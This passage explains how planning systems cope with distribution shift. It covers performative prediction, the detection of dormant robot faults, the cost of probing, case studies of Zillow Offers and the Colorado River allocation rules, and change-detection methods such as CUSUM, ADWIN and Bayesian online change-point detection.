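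A planning system can cause distribution shift by acting on what it has learned. Suppose a supermarket's records show that occasional discounts clear surplus stock, so its planner starts discounting every Friday. Regular customers learn to wait for Friday, and the discounted sales mostly replace sales at full price.

A system can have this problem even when its forecasts are good. Lucas noted that forecasters kept their models accurate from quarter to quarter by adjusting them to recent errors, which he considered sensible for short-term forecasting. But an optimiser also has to predict the effects of actions it has not been taking. Lucas thought economists could estimate how people would respond to a new policy if it followed a stable rule that people understood, but not if it consisted of unannounced, one-off decisions.

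### Stable and optimal models

Performative prediction is a general theory of models that change their own data. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a lender that approves applicants because they wear Oxford shoes. Soon all applicants will wear them, and the shoes will no longer predict repayment.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's expected loss on that distribution is its performative risk:

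PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it minimises PR(θ), which evaluates each model on the data that model would produce. A model θ_S is performatively stable if it minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ_S), so no other model would do better on the data θ_S produces. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, even if another model has a lower PR.

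Suppose the shop now also records unmet demand, but full shelves attract customers. Each extra unit on display raises mean demand by 0.2, so an order of q units produces mean demand of 79 + 0.2q. An order of 105 produces mean demand of 100. The best order for that demand is 105, so the shop keeps ordering 105. The optimal order is about 116, which earns 529 a day instead of 523, because the extra stock brings in some of the customers who buy it. If the shop tried 116, it would see mean demand of 102, conclude that it had overstocked, and cut the order to 107 at the next refit.

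Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining converges. Their condition uses three constants:

- ε limits how far the data distribution moves for each unit of change in θ. They measure this by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.
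- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss in θ.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

ρ = εβ/γ.

If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round reduces the remaining distance to at most ρ times its previous value. The shop estimates mean demand by minimising squared error, for which β and γ are equal, so ρ is 0.2. Starting from an order of 65, the shop would order 97, then 103, then 105.

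Retraining can fail if any of these conditions does not hold. In one counterexample by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that sends drivers leaving a concert down a fast side road, which then jams. A system refitted after each concert could similarly keep switching between the side road and the main road.

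Planning systems are especially prone to such jumps because a tiny change in a forecast can change which action is best, and that action affects the data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a medical example in which doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold. The paper also proves that stable mixtures of models exist, so choosing at random among several models can be an alternative when retraining a single model does not lead to a stable result.

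Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together if the model's effect on the data is weak enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases with ρ between ½ and 1 in which retraining converges to the only stable model, which has the highest performative risk of any model.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether a model is stable is much easier than checking whether it is optimal. Data collected under the current model are enough to check stability, but optimality depends on what would happen under every alternative. The shop's records from orders of 105 cannot show that ordering 116 would attract more customers, so the shop has to try a larger order and account for that order's effect when interpreting the result.

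### Changes that the current policy cannot reveal

Sometimes the current policy produces no evidence of a change. Suppose a courier's planner avoids a closed bridge. When the bridge reopens, the firm's travel records don't show it, because none of its vans go there.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study this problem in machines. A robot may not use a weakened joint in its present task but may need it in the next one. They call a change in mechanism i dormant under a policy π if

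P(observations | π, no change) = P(observations | π, mechanism i changed)

for every possible sequence of observations up to the next task. Since the two distributions are identical, more data from the same policy cannot help, and neither can a more sensitive alarm based on prediction errors. The system has to act differently to learn anything.

Their method uses short test movements, each designed to exercise one mechanism. For every test, a model predicts the response of a healthy machine and that of a machine with a known fault. Let h be the difference between the two predictions and r the difference between the observed response and the healthy prediction. The score is

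S = (r · h) / ‖h‖,

which measures how far the response has moved in the direction that the fault would push it. The system uses the score to update the probability of a fault in each mechanism. It then picks the test that promises the largest reduction in risk for its cost, giving more weight to mechanisms that future tasks are likely to need.

The system also uses this score to help estimate g, the fraction of its strength that the mechanism has kept, but only if the response is more likely under a fault than in a healthy machine. It then multiplies its commands to the mechanism by E[g]/E[g²]. This factor is 2 if g is certainly 0.5, but only about 1.7 if g is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Finally, the system calculates a lower bound on its performance in each possible task and switches to a safe fallback if the bound is too low.

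Nguyen and Huynh compared the method with seven others that had the same tests and budget. In simulations with two further trials to measure the fault, it detected 76% of changes, compared with 60% for the best alternative and 34% for tests chosen at random. When a joint kept 35% of its strength, the method's return on later tasks was 0.94, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative. However, it detected only 20% of changes with two tests before the next task, and 48% with four.

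The results also varied between machines. On a simulated humanoid, the method detected 16.5% of changes, while one competing method detected 24%. Its advantage disappeared for mild faults, whose effects were hard to distinguish from noise. The performance bounds had a violation rate of 15% in the main comparison and 27% in a test with fault strengths absent from the calibration data. The theory assumes that at most one mechanism changes and that the system already has a suitable test for it, so an unforeseen kind of change could still go undetected.

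### What a probe costs

A probe is an action taken partly for the information it yields. For example, the shop could order 180 units for one day, which would very likely be enough to reveal that day's full demand even if the mean has risen to 140. If mean demand is still 100, the probe costs about 243 in lost profit. If it has risen to 140, the probe earns about 678, which is 51 more than the usual order would.

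A single day is weak evidence, because daily demand varies by 20 around its mean. The average of five days varies by only about 9, so a rise of 40 would stand out. If nothing has changed, those five days cost about 1,215, as much as the shop would lose by missing a real rise for nine days. That is worth spending when the shop has reason to suspect that demand has risen, but not every week.

The shop can often spot a change in demand without probing, by watching how often it sells out. Under the old demand it sells out on 40% of days, so ten sold-out days in a row would have a probability of only about one in ten thousand. But the shop can't work out how much to order from the sell-out rate alone. At the current order, it would sell out equally often if demand had mean 140 and standard deviation 20 or mean 175 and standard deviation 40, although the best orders are 145 and 185 respectively.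 A sensible shop would therefore probe when the sell-out rate jumps.

Better measurement may reduce the need for probes. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) finds that not seeing lost sales costs about ten times as much as ignoring the value of learning when choosing an order, though neither cost is very large. The paper therefore advises managers to concentrate on measuring or estimating lost sales. A shop could start by recording when the shelf empties or which unavailable items customers ask for.

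Probing is easiest to justify when a mistake would do little harm and the result could change a decision that the system will repeat many times. Kumar and Mouchtaki point out that frequent changes to orders can disrupt suppliers and logistics. A test movement by a damaged machine may be dangerous. A dormant fault does no harm until a task needs the failed part, so a robot that will only do its present job does not need to be tested for one.

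Even a well-chosen probe does not help if the model cannot learn from the result. Suppose the airline in Eijken's example protects all 60 seats again on flight 300. It would sell 50 tickets at the full fare and earn 20,000 instead of 5,000. But adding that result to the 299 earlier ones would leave the model's 75th percentile unchanged, so the airline would protect ten seats on the next flight. To learn from the probe, the airline needs a model that relates full-fare sales to the number of seats protected.

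## Two deployed systems: Zillow's home buying and Colorado River allocation

Few organisations disclose enough about their planning to show why they kept following an outdated plan, but the property website Zillow and the agencies that manage the Colorado River have disclosed a good deal. Zillow's market changed within months, while the river has been running low for about 25 years.

### From a price forecast to an offer

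In 2018 Zillow launched Zillow Offers, a service that bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them. Its profit depended on what each home would sell for three to six months later. In Zillow's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), chief executive Rich Barton said the company had used historical data and many simulations to check that it could forecast those prices accurately enough.

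Zillow calculates an offer by subtracting its expected costs from the forecast resale price. Suppose it expects to resell a home for $400,000 and to spend $30,000 on repairs, upkeep and selling costs. At a purchase price of $370,000, it expects to break even. If the home then sells for 5% less than forecast, Zillow loses $20,000, because it has already paid the seller and the builders.

Zillow aimed to keep its margin within 2 percentage points of breakeven, a gain or loss of up to $8,000 on a $400,000 home. Barton wanted Zillow to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker", earning a small return for a convenient service instead of betting on house prices.

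The margin was 576 basis points above breakeven in the second quarter of 2021, and Zillow expected it to be 500 to 700 below in the fourth. On a $400,000 home, that is a change from a profit of about $23,000 to a loss of $20,000 to $28,000. In its November results, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The same day, it announced it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

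### Why Zillow paid too much

Chief financial officer Allen Parker told analysts that house prices were still rising in the months before the closure, but much more slowly than before. A slowdown is enough to cause losses if the forecast extrapolates recent growth. For example, if prices have been rising by 2% a month and the rate drops to 0.5%, a four-month forecast that assumes the old rate will be about 6% too high. When an analyst asked how much of the swing came from optimistic forecasts and how much from the market itself, Barton answered that it was "forecasting volatility". The slowdown explains the timing of the losses, which occurred because the forecasts missed it. GeekWire reported at the time that the rival home buyers Opendoor, Offerpad and Redfin had not announced a similar pause.

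Zillow first blamed limited renovation capacity. Two weeks before the closure, it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a shortage of workers and a backlog of homes. The backlog was real, since Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, sold only 3,032 and ended with 9,790 in stock. It explains why revenue from home sales fell short of target, and each month's delay added upkeep costs and exposure to the market. But while prices were still rising, a delay would not by itself make a home worth less than Zillow had paid for it.

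Sellers may also have accepted mainly the offers that were too high, because owners know their homes' defects and can compare bids. This resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the seller makes the choice. Only about 10% of serious sellers accepted Zillow's offer. Suppose Zillow's valuation errors averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 4%. If the sellers who accepted were exactly the tenth with the most generous offers, Zillow would overpay by 7% on average. If willingness to sell had a correlation of only 0.3 with the valuation error, the average overpayment would be about 2%.

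Determining which figure is closer would require comparing accepted offers with refused ones, because the acceptance rate alone is not enough. Selection presumably also affected purchases in the spring, when Zillow earned nearly three times its upper limit, so selection alone cannot explain the swing. Its effect may have worsened as the market slowed, because offers based on the old growth rate would look increasingly attractive to owners who followed local prices.

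Managers' decisions contributed too. Parker said that after a good first quarter they chose to buy homes faster, while the forecasts were lagging behind rising prices. Press reports after the closure described decisions to bid above the model's prices to win more homes, and shareholders made similar allegations in a lawsuit. If the reports are right, part of the overpayment was deliberate, and a better forecast would not have prevented it.

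Outside analyses confirm that Zillow overpaid but do not show why. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, described a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes Zillow had for sale. In Austin, Zillow's purchase prices implied that its homes had gained 27% a year since their previous sale, while the city's average gain over five years was 6% a year. Either deliberate overbidding or a model that extrapolated a boom could have produced this pattern. The investment bank KeyBanc examined 650 of Zillow's homes and found 66% listed below cost, by an average of 4.5%. Both samples left out homes that had already sold, which probably included many of Zillow's better purchases.

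In the best-supported account, Zillow overpaid for each home because it missed a slowdown, and it overpaid for more homes because it had decided to buy faster just before the slowdown. It remains uncertain how much seller selection and bids above the model's estimates each contributed. In February, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the remaining homes faster than expected and at better margins than it had projected. Its autumn forecasts had therefore been too pessimistic, after its summer forecasts had been too optimistic.

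### What Zillow could see, and when

Zillow learned how wrong a price forecast was only when it resold the home, which might be four months after buying it. In that time, at the third quarter's pace of about 105 purchases a day, it would buy more than 12,000 homes. It therefore needed earlier evidence, such as the number of homes being sold in the market. Kahn reports that in the price range where Zillow was most active, annual growth in sales peaked at 48% in May 2021 and later dropped to about 3%.

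Zillow had an earlier warning in August, when it reported a margin of 576 basis points. This was further outside the intended range than some of the losses it would forecast in November, and it showed that the price forecasts had been several per cent too low. As with the shop whose demand rose to 140, higher profit made the error easy to overlook. Barton told investors that month that the business "continues to accelerate", and Zillow more than doubled its purchases that quarter.

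Zillow's model did not predict that price growth would slow, but few forecasters time such turns well. The managers made a separate mistake by not acting on what they knew. By August they knew that forecast errors could be almost three times as large as the business could bear, yet they still increased the number of homes exposed to those errors. By the time they stopped, Zillow was under contract to buy about 8,200 more homes, and it went ahead although it expected to lose money on them.

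Barton told analysts that Zillow could solve its operational problems and, in most markets, its forecasting problems. But the business needed to be much larger to make consistent profits, and at 10 or 20 times its size another error like this one could endanger the whole company. Zillow closed the service because it expected further surprises however much it changed the model.

### A river divided on a wet record

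The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. Its operating rules resemble the stored policies described earlier, although no optimiser drew up its allocations. Managers use reservoir levels to look up how much water to release and how much each state may take.

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 allocated 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year to the Upper Basin (mainly Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the Lower Basin (mainly Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres. The negotiators had roughly two decades of measurements, which suggested an average flow of about 16.4 maf a year, so they thought they were leaving a surplus. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 maf a year, bringing the total to 16.5 maf.

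Those two decades were unusually wet. In 1976 Charles Stockton and Gordon Jacoby used tree rings to reconstruct about 450 years of flows. They estimated a long-run average of about 13.5 maf and found that the early twentieth century was among the wettest periods in the reconstruction. Eric Kuhn and John Fleck show in *Science Be Dammed* (2019) that by the late 1920s the government hydrologist Eugene LaRue and a panel of engineers reporting to Congress had both already warned that the river carried less water than the Compact's supporters assumed.

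Flows have since dropped below even the twentieth-century average. They have been 21% lower this century and 32% lower over the last seven years, at 10.3 maf a year, according to the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026). These figures imply an average of about 15.2 maf a year in the twentieth century and 12.0 in this one. The 16.5 maf allocated each year is 60% more than the river has carried on average over the last seven years.

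### How the reservoir rules kept the old figures

Two large reservoirs even out the flow. Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, stores water from the Upper Basin and releases it to Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam, which supplies the Lower Basin and Mexico. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) sets out two long-standing figures, a target release of at least 8.23 maf a year from Lake Powell and an allowance of 7.5 maf for the Lower Basin states in a "normal" year. Neither figure depends on how much water has recently entered the river.

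The table gives an approximate annual budget for Lake Mead in maf, assuming that 0.8 flows in from tributaries below Lake Powell and Mexico receives its full 1.5. The department estimates losses of 1.3 from evaporation and other causes at and below Lake Mead.

| Situation | From Lake Powell | Tributaries | Lower Basin states | Mexico | Losses | Change in Lake Mead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 8.23 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
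| Deepest cut under the 2007 rules | 8.23 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 2027–2028 cut, old release | 8.23 | 0.8 | 6.25 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| 2027–2028 cut, release of 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.25 | 1.5 | 1.3 | −2.3 |

So Lake Mead loses water in a normal year unless Lake Powell has extra water to release. This did little harm while the river was high, and both reservoirs were almost full in 1999. By January 2005 they had lost water equal to about half their combined capacity.

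The federal government responded with the 2007 Interim Guidelines, which reduced deliveries when Lake Mead fell to set levels. The largest cut to the Lower Basin states was 0.5 million acre-feet, much less than the annual shortfall, so the lake could keep falling even with that cut in effect.

How the guidelines were tested helps explain why such small cuts seemed adequate. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, simulated future flows mainly by replaying the record from 1906 to 2005. It did 100 runs, each starting in a different year. Every historical year appeared equally often at each point in the simulated future, so the average inflow was always the old mean of about 15 maf. The runs included droughts, but a typical run returned to twentieth-century conditions. The bureau also tested longer tree-ring records, but only in a supplementary analysis.

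Actual flows were well below average in nearly half the years from 2008 to 2025, yet releases from Lake Powell averaged 8.5 maf a year between 2008 and 2026. The Lower Basin's first official shortage took effect only in 2022. A 2019 agreement had raised the maximum cut to 1.1 maf, but storage kept falling. The University of Colorado's *Low Point for Colorado River Storage* (2026) reports that combined storage fell on 12 July 2026 to its lowest level since 1957, before Lake Powell existed.

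The reservoirs helped keep the old plan in place, because farms and cities kept receiving water while storage fell. The Upper Basin had also never used its full share, so for decades the river did not have to supply all the water that had been allocated. And because the allocations are legal entitlements, a state that accepted a lower estimate of the flow risked losing water to its neighbours.

The original error was a failure of the model, which relied on a short and unrepresentative record, though better estimates existed within a few years. By 2005 the planners had tree-ring evidence of a lower average, and two reservoirs were half empty. Keeping the fixed figures after that was mostly a failure to act. One reasonable ground for delay was that the drought might end and the old average return.

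### Is stationarity dead?

That hope is tied to a wider dispute about how to plan water supplies. Hydrologists call a process stationary if its probability distribution stays the same over time, apart from seasonal changes. Wet and dry years still occur, but the mean, the spread and the chance of extremes are constant, so engineers can estimate them from past records.

In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), Christopher Milly and colleagues argued that planners should no longer assume stationarity by default, because human-caused climate change was altering rainfall, evaporation and river flow. A longer record would therefore not necessarily give better estimates. They wanted planners to use probabilities that change over time, based on both observations and climate model projections.

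Several hydrologists objected. Harry Lins and Timothy Cohn, in *Stationarity: Wanted Dead or Alive?* (2011), suggested that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be better than a sophisticated one whose relation to reality is uncertain. Alberto Montanari and Demetris Koutsoyiannis, in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* (2014), argued that stationarity is a property of models, not of rivers. A stationary model can produce decades-long wet or dry spells. A nonstationary model may only add uncertainty unless there is a trustworthy account of how its parameters will change.

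The objection has most force where wet and dry years cluster. Hydrologists measure this persistence with the Hurst coefficient H, which is 0.5 for independent years and approaches 1 as clustering becomes stronger. If yearly flows have standard deviation σ, the standard error of an average over n years is

σ / n^(1−H).

If σ is 4.3 maf for the Colorado and the years are independent, a century of data gives the mean with a standard error of 0.43 maf. With the same σ but H at 0.73, about the average Harold Hurst found in long natural records, the standard error is 1.24 maf, so a century of data is only as informative as 12 independent years.

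Persistence also makes the flow record alone weaker evidence of a permanent change than it appears. This century's average flow is about 3.2 maf below the last century's. If the true mean had stayed the same, the probability of a drop at least that large over 26 years would be about 1 in 2,500 with independent years, but about 1 in 27 with H at 0.73.

But there is physical evidence too. Higher temperatures increase evaporation and the water that plants take up, so less of each year's snow and rain reaches the river. Brad Udall and Jonathan Overpeck called this a "hot drought" in an earlier paper. In their chapter for the Colorado River Research Group, they find that temperatures have kept rising and that precipitation has now declined sharply too. In its introduction, the group warns that a few storms brought by El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, would not solve the problem.

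Neither side's argument supports the old operating figures. A stationary model with strong persistence would forecast that a long dry spell will probably continue for some years, and its estimate of the long-run mean would be very uncertain. Smaller deliveries are therefore justified now under either view. The two views differ about the more distant future, because flows could eventually recover if the dry spell reflects persistence but would probably fall further with continued warming. The evidence favours planning for lower flows on the Colorado, with enough flexibility to use extra water if it comes.

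### The rules that replaced the 2007 guidelines

The 2007 guidelines governed operations until 30 September 2026. The seven states failed to agree on a successor, so on 21 August the Department of the Interior adopted its own ten-year framework, under which it expects to issue new operating rules every two years. The department acknowledged that existing agreements had not reduced the risk enough and that the decline in runoff would probably continue or worsen.

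The first set of rules covers 2027 and 2028. Managers will normally choose an initial release from Lake Powell, between 6 and 8.23 maf, that should keep the lake above 3,510 feet (Bureau of Reclamation, *Future Colorado River Operations*, 2026). At 3,490 feet, the dam can no longer generate electricity, and water can leave only through outlets that engineers do not trust for long-term use. If necessary, managers can reduce the release to 5 maf after consultation.

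The Lower Basin states must cut their use by 1.25 million acre-feet in each of the two years. According to Western Water's *The Decision* (2026), Arizona's share is 760,000 acre-feet, California's 440,000 and Nevada's 50,000. These cuts are about 27%, 10% and 17% of the states' allocations.

The cut almost exactly closes the gap in a normal year, as the table above shows, but only if Lake Powell supplies 8.23 maf. If Lake Powell releases 6 maf, the level managers adopted in 2026, Lake Mead would lose about 2.3 maf a year before any Mexican cuts or additional conservation. The rules therefore require consultation on further action if forecasts put Lake Mead below 1,010 feet. The wider framework allows much larger cuts, and the department's simulations included reductions of up to 3 maf for the three states.

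The department also considered a rule that would have updated automatically. Under its "Supply Driven" alternative, the release from Lake Powell would be 65% of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. At the recent average of 10.3 maf, the release would be 6.7 maf, and it would reach 8.23 maf only if the flow recovered to about 12.7 maf. This rule would lower releases within a few years of a decline in flow, without new negotiations. The framework that the department chose relies on officials to make the adjustment and still includes the 8.23 maf objective.

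The legal disputes also still involve the old figures. The University of Colorado reported that the ten-year flow at Lee Ferry, the dividing point between the basins, would drop below 82.3 maf in September 2026. Some people regard that total, which equals ten years of releases at 8.23 maf, as a threshold for claims under the Compact. Nevada has sued over the new federal plan, and in October Arizona asked to join the case. *'Drawing a line in the sand'* (Heath, 2026) describes the case as a fight over how the seven states should share the cuts. In November the federal government asked for more time to respond.

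The new rules were in force in early December 2026, but the division of the cuts could still change. On 4 December, Hager (2026) reported in *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* that the federal government had received a draft agreement between Arizona, California and Nevada. California's main farm and city water agencies still disagreed about the cutbacks.

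## Detecting change from prediction errors

At Zillow and on the Colorado River, people had to notice that a forecast had gone wrong. Software can partly automate this by comparing each forecast with its outcome and raising an alarm when the errors no longer look like ordinary noise. The hard part is telling a real change from chance. In the rest of this section, the shop counts the customers it turns away, so it knows each day's full demand.

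### The CUSUM test

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps one running number, S, which starts at zero. To watch for a fall in demand, the shop does three things each evening:

1. It standardises the residual: z = (forecast − demand) / σ.
2. It updates the sum: S becomes max(0, S + z − k).
3. It raises an alarm if S is greater than h.

The allowance k makes S drift downwards while the forecast is right. The floor at zero stops a good month from pushing S negative, which would mask a later fall. The threshold h sets how much evidence must accumulate to trigger the alarm.

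With k = 1, h = 4 and σ still at 20, an ordinary day with demand of 90 gives a z of 0.5, and S stays at zero. Then mean demand falls to 60, and demand over the next five days is 72, 55, 48, 66 and 61. S rises to 0.4, 1.65, 3.25, 3.95 and 4.9, passing h and triggering the alarm on the fifth day. Even the lowest of those values, 48, is one that demand would reach or fall below by chance about once in 215 days under the old mean.

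Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, set k to half the shift that the analyst wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. The reason lies in the likelihoods. If the mean falls by δ standard deviations and demand is normal, the logarithm of how much likelier a day's demand is under the new mean than under the old one is

δ · (z − δ/2).

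With k = δ/2, S adds up the evidence for a change, up to a constant factor of δ. A fall from 100 to 60 is two standard deviations, so k = 1. A fall from 100 to 90 is half a standard deviation, so k = 0.25.

### Delay against false alarms

The average time until an alarm follows from an approximation that David Siegmund published in 1985 and that Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use. With Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166,

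average time to alarm = [exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²).

Setting δ to zero gives the average time to a false alarm. The table applies the formula to two versions of the test. For comparison, the last row shows a simpler rule that raises an alarm whenever a day's value is more than three standard deviations below the forecast.

| Rule | False alarm every | Delay after a fall to 90 | Delay after a fall to 60 |
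|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, k = 1, h = 4 | 15,344 days | 338 days | 4.7 days |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 | 738 days | 28.7 days | 5.1 days |
| Any day below 40 | 741 days | 161 days | 6.3 days |

The second and third rules have almost the same false-alarm rate, but CUSUM detects the small fall more than five times as fast because it accumulates errors from earlier days. The first rule barely detects the small fall. The second rule detects the large fall almost as quickly as the first, so a shop with a single product could reasonably use the second and accept a false alarm every two years. A retailer with 10,000 products would get about 14 false alarms a day from the second rule, compared with fewer than one from the first. Monitoring for rises as well as falls would double both numbers.

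A long delay in detecting a small change can cost less than a short delay in detecting a large one. Ordering 105 when mean demand is 90 costs about 9 a day, so 29 days of delay cost about 260. Five days of delay after mean demand fell to 60 cost nearly twice as much.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer at the price of a longer delay. With k = 1, each extra unit of h adds about a day to the delay after a fall to 60 and multiplies the time between false alarms by about 7.4. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 how good this exchange can get, in a result that Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, review. Let γ be the average time to a false alarm and I the average evidence that one observation provides after the change, which is δ²/2 for a shift in a normal mean. As γ grows without limit, the smallest possible delay behaves like

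(log γ) / I.

Lorden measured delay as the average delay following whichever history before the change makes detection slowest. By his formula, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 1.2 days to the delay in detecting the fall to 60, and 18 days for the fall to 90.

The formula applies in the limit of very rare false alarms, so delays can be shorter in ordinary use. For the fall to 90 with a false alarm every 738 days, it gives about 53 days, while CUSUM takes 29. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case delay for any given false-alarm interval, not just long ones. His proof assumes independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. The shop can estimate the first distribution from its records but has to guess the second.

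### ADWIN's adaptive window

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduces ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which keeps a window of recent values and adjusts its length to the data. After each new value, ADWIN looks for a point that splits the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it reports a change and drops the older part. A sensitivity setting determines how different the averages must be, and the paper proves bounds on the rates of false and missed detections.

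ADWIN's window grows until it detects a change, so it can eventually find small changes. After 200 days at a mean of 100, ten days at 60 differ from the earlier average by about six standard errors. Ten days at 90 differ by only 1.5, but a hundred such days differ by about four. ADWIN requires a larger difference than an ordinary significance test would, because it checks many splits and does not assume a normal distribution, so it is usually slower than a CUSUM tuned to the size of the shift. But it also gives the shop a window of recent days from which to compute a new forecast, and some systems also use the alarm to trigger retraining.

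*FLAME* (2024), which uses drift detectors to maintain models spread over many devices, describes ADWIN as suited to both gradual and abrupt change. Gradual change is still harder to handle, because no split cleanly separates old data from new and the window always keeps some outdated days. ADWIN also compares only averages, so if demand became more erratic around the same mean, it would miss the change unless the shop gave it squared residuals instead.

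### Bayesian online change-point detection

Rather than waiting for a threshold, a program can keep track of how probable it is that a change has happened. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, do this through the run length, the time since the last change. The program holds a probability for every possible run length and updates all of them when a new value arrives:

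1. For each run length r, it computes how likely the new value is under a model fitted only to the last r values, and multiplies the probability of r by that likelihood.
2. It moves a share 1 − H of each result to run length r + 1, because the regime continues, and a share H to run length zero, because the regime ends.
3. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

H is the hazard rate, the chance that a regime ends at any given step. A shop that expects a change about every 250 days would set it to 1/250. Suppose the shop also expects any new mean to be normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 40, and demand is then exactly 60 every day. The probability of a recent change is about 2% after the first day, 32% after the third and 95% after the fifth, so the detection delay is close to CUSUM's.

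The forecast is an average over all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, so it begins to move before the evidence for a change is conclusive. *ARCADE* (2025) uses a change probability in a similar way to control a robot, adjusting the confidence placed in the current model instead of waiting for the residual to cross a fixed limit. The run-length method can also detect changes other than a shift in the mean. Adams and MacKay applied it to daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 1972 to 1975, fixing the mean at zero and letting only the variance jump.

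The program's weak point is its assumption that data within a regime come from one fixed distribution. It would have to approximate a steady fall of half a unit a day with a series of short regimes. Adams and MacKay also treat each regime's parameters as independent of the previous regime's, so when an earlier regime returns, the program has to learn it again from scratch.

### Late, missed and false alarms

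All three methods need outcomes, and some outcomes arrive late. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that true outcomes can also be costly to obtain, and that detectors can monitor the model's inputs instead.

According to the same study, it is hard to distinguish noise from real drift with either kind of detector. Monitoring inputs alone also cannot detect a change in how outcomes depend on them. At Zillow, a test on resale prices would have started about four months late. The first prediction errors would have come from the homes that sold fastest, which were probably not the ones Zillow had overpaid for most. Checking one-month-ahead forecasts of local prices would have given a faster but less direct signal.

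The forecast and the outcome must also measure the same thing. If the shop went back to recording only sales, it would sell an average of 94.3 units a day while forecasting demand of 100. That gap is 0.29 standard deviations, more than the allowance of 0.25, so S would climb even if demand had not changed. The more sensitive CUSUM would raise a false alarm roughly every four months instead of every two years. Comparing sales with expected sales would remove this bias.

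Seasons cause a similar problem. If demand drops to 90 every January and the model doesn't account for it, the sensitive test will often raise its alarm near the end of the month, just before demand recovers. *FLAME* reports that KSWIN, a detector that compares the distributions of older and newer data, produces many false positives on strongly periodic data when its window is large. The usual remedy is to build the season into the forecast and test the remaining errors. But if a competitor opens in January, the shop may then mistake the resulting fall in demand for the usual winter dip.

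Residuals can also be autocorrelated, so that a bad day tends to follow another bad day. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5, sums of residuals vary about √3 times as much as they would if the residuals were independent. The sensitive test would then raise a false alarm roughly every two or three months. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory with autocorrelated temperature readings, where standard control charts would have stopped production far more often than the existing rules did.

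Analysts often handle correlated residuals by predicting each residual from the previous ones and testing only the unpredictable part, which *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) calls pre-whitening. This restores the false-alarm rate but not the speed of detection. With a correlation of 0.5 and a false alarm every 738 days, detecting the fall to 90 would take about 62 days instead of 29, because correlated days carry less information. The correlation may also change, and *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) shows that one particular new value makes a change hardest to detect.

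Outliers cause the most trouble for the Bayesian method. If roadworks closed the street and demand were zero for one day, the probability of a change in the example above would rise to about 98%. One ordinary day would bring it back to about 30%, but an automatic system might already have acted. The same closure would raise CUSUM, with k = 1, from zero to its threshold of 4.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, changed the update so that a value's influence grows with its distance from the forecast up to a point, then shrinks. Under mild conditions, no single value can then lead the method to judge a change more likely than not. On real data, their version cut the share of false change points from over 90% to zero. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*,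 similarly found that among methods that fit change points by minimising a loss, only those with a bounded loss withstand arbitrarily extreme outliers. This protection slows detection somewhat, since a real collapse in demand also takes more than one day to register.

### When the model is still learning

In the cases so far, the forecast's error was stable before the change. A reinforcement learning agent that keeps training has no such baseline, because its prediction errors shift as it learns. An error limit suited to the trained model would raise false alarms during training, and one loose enough for early training could miss later changes.

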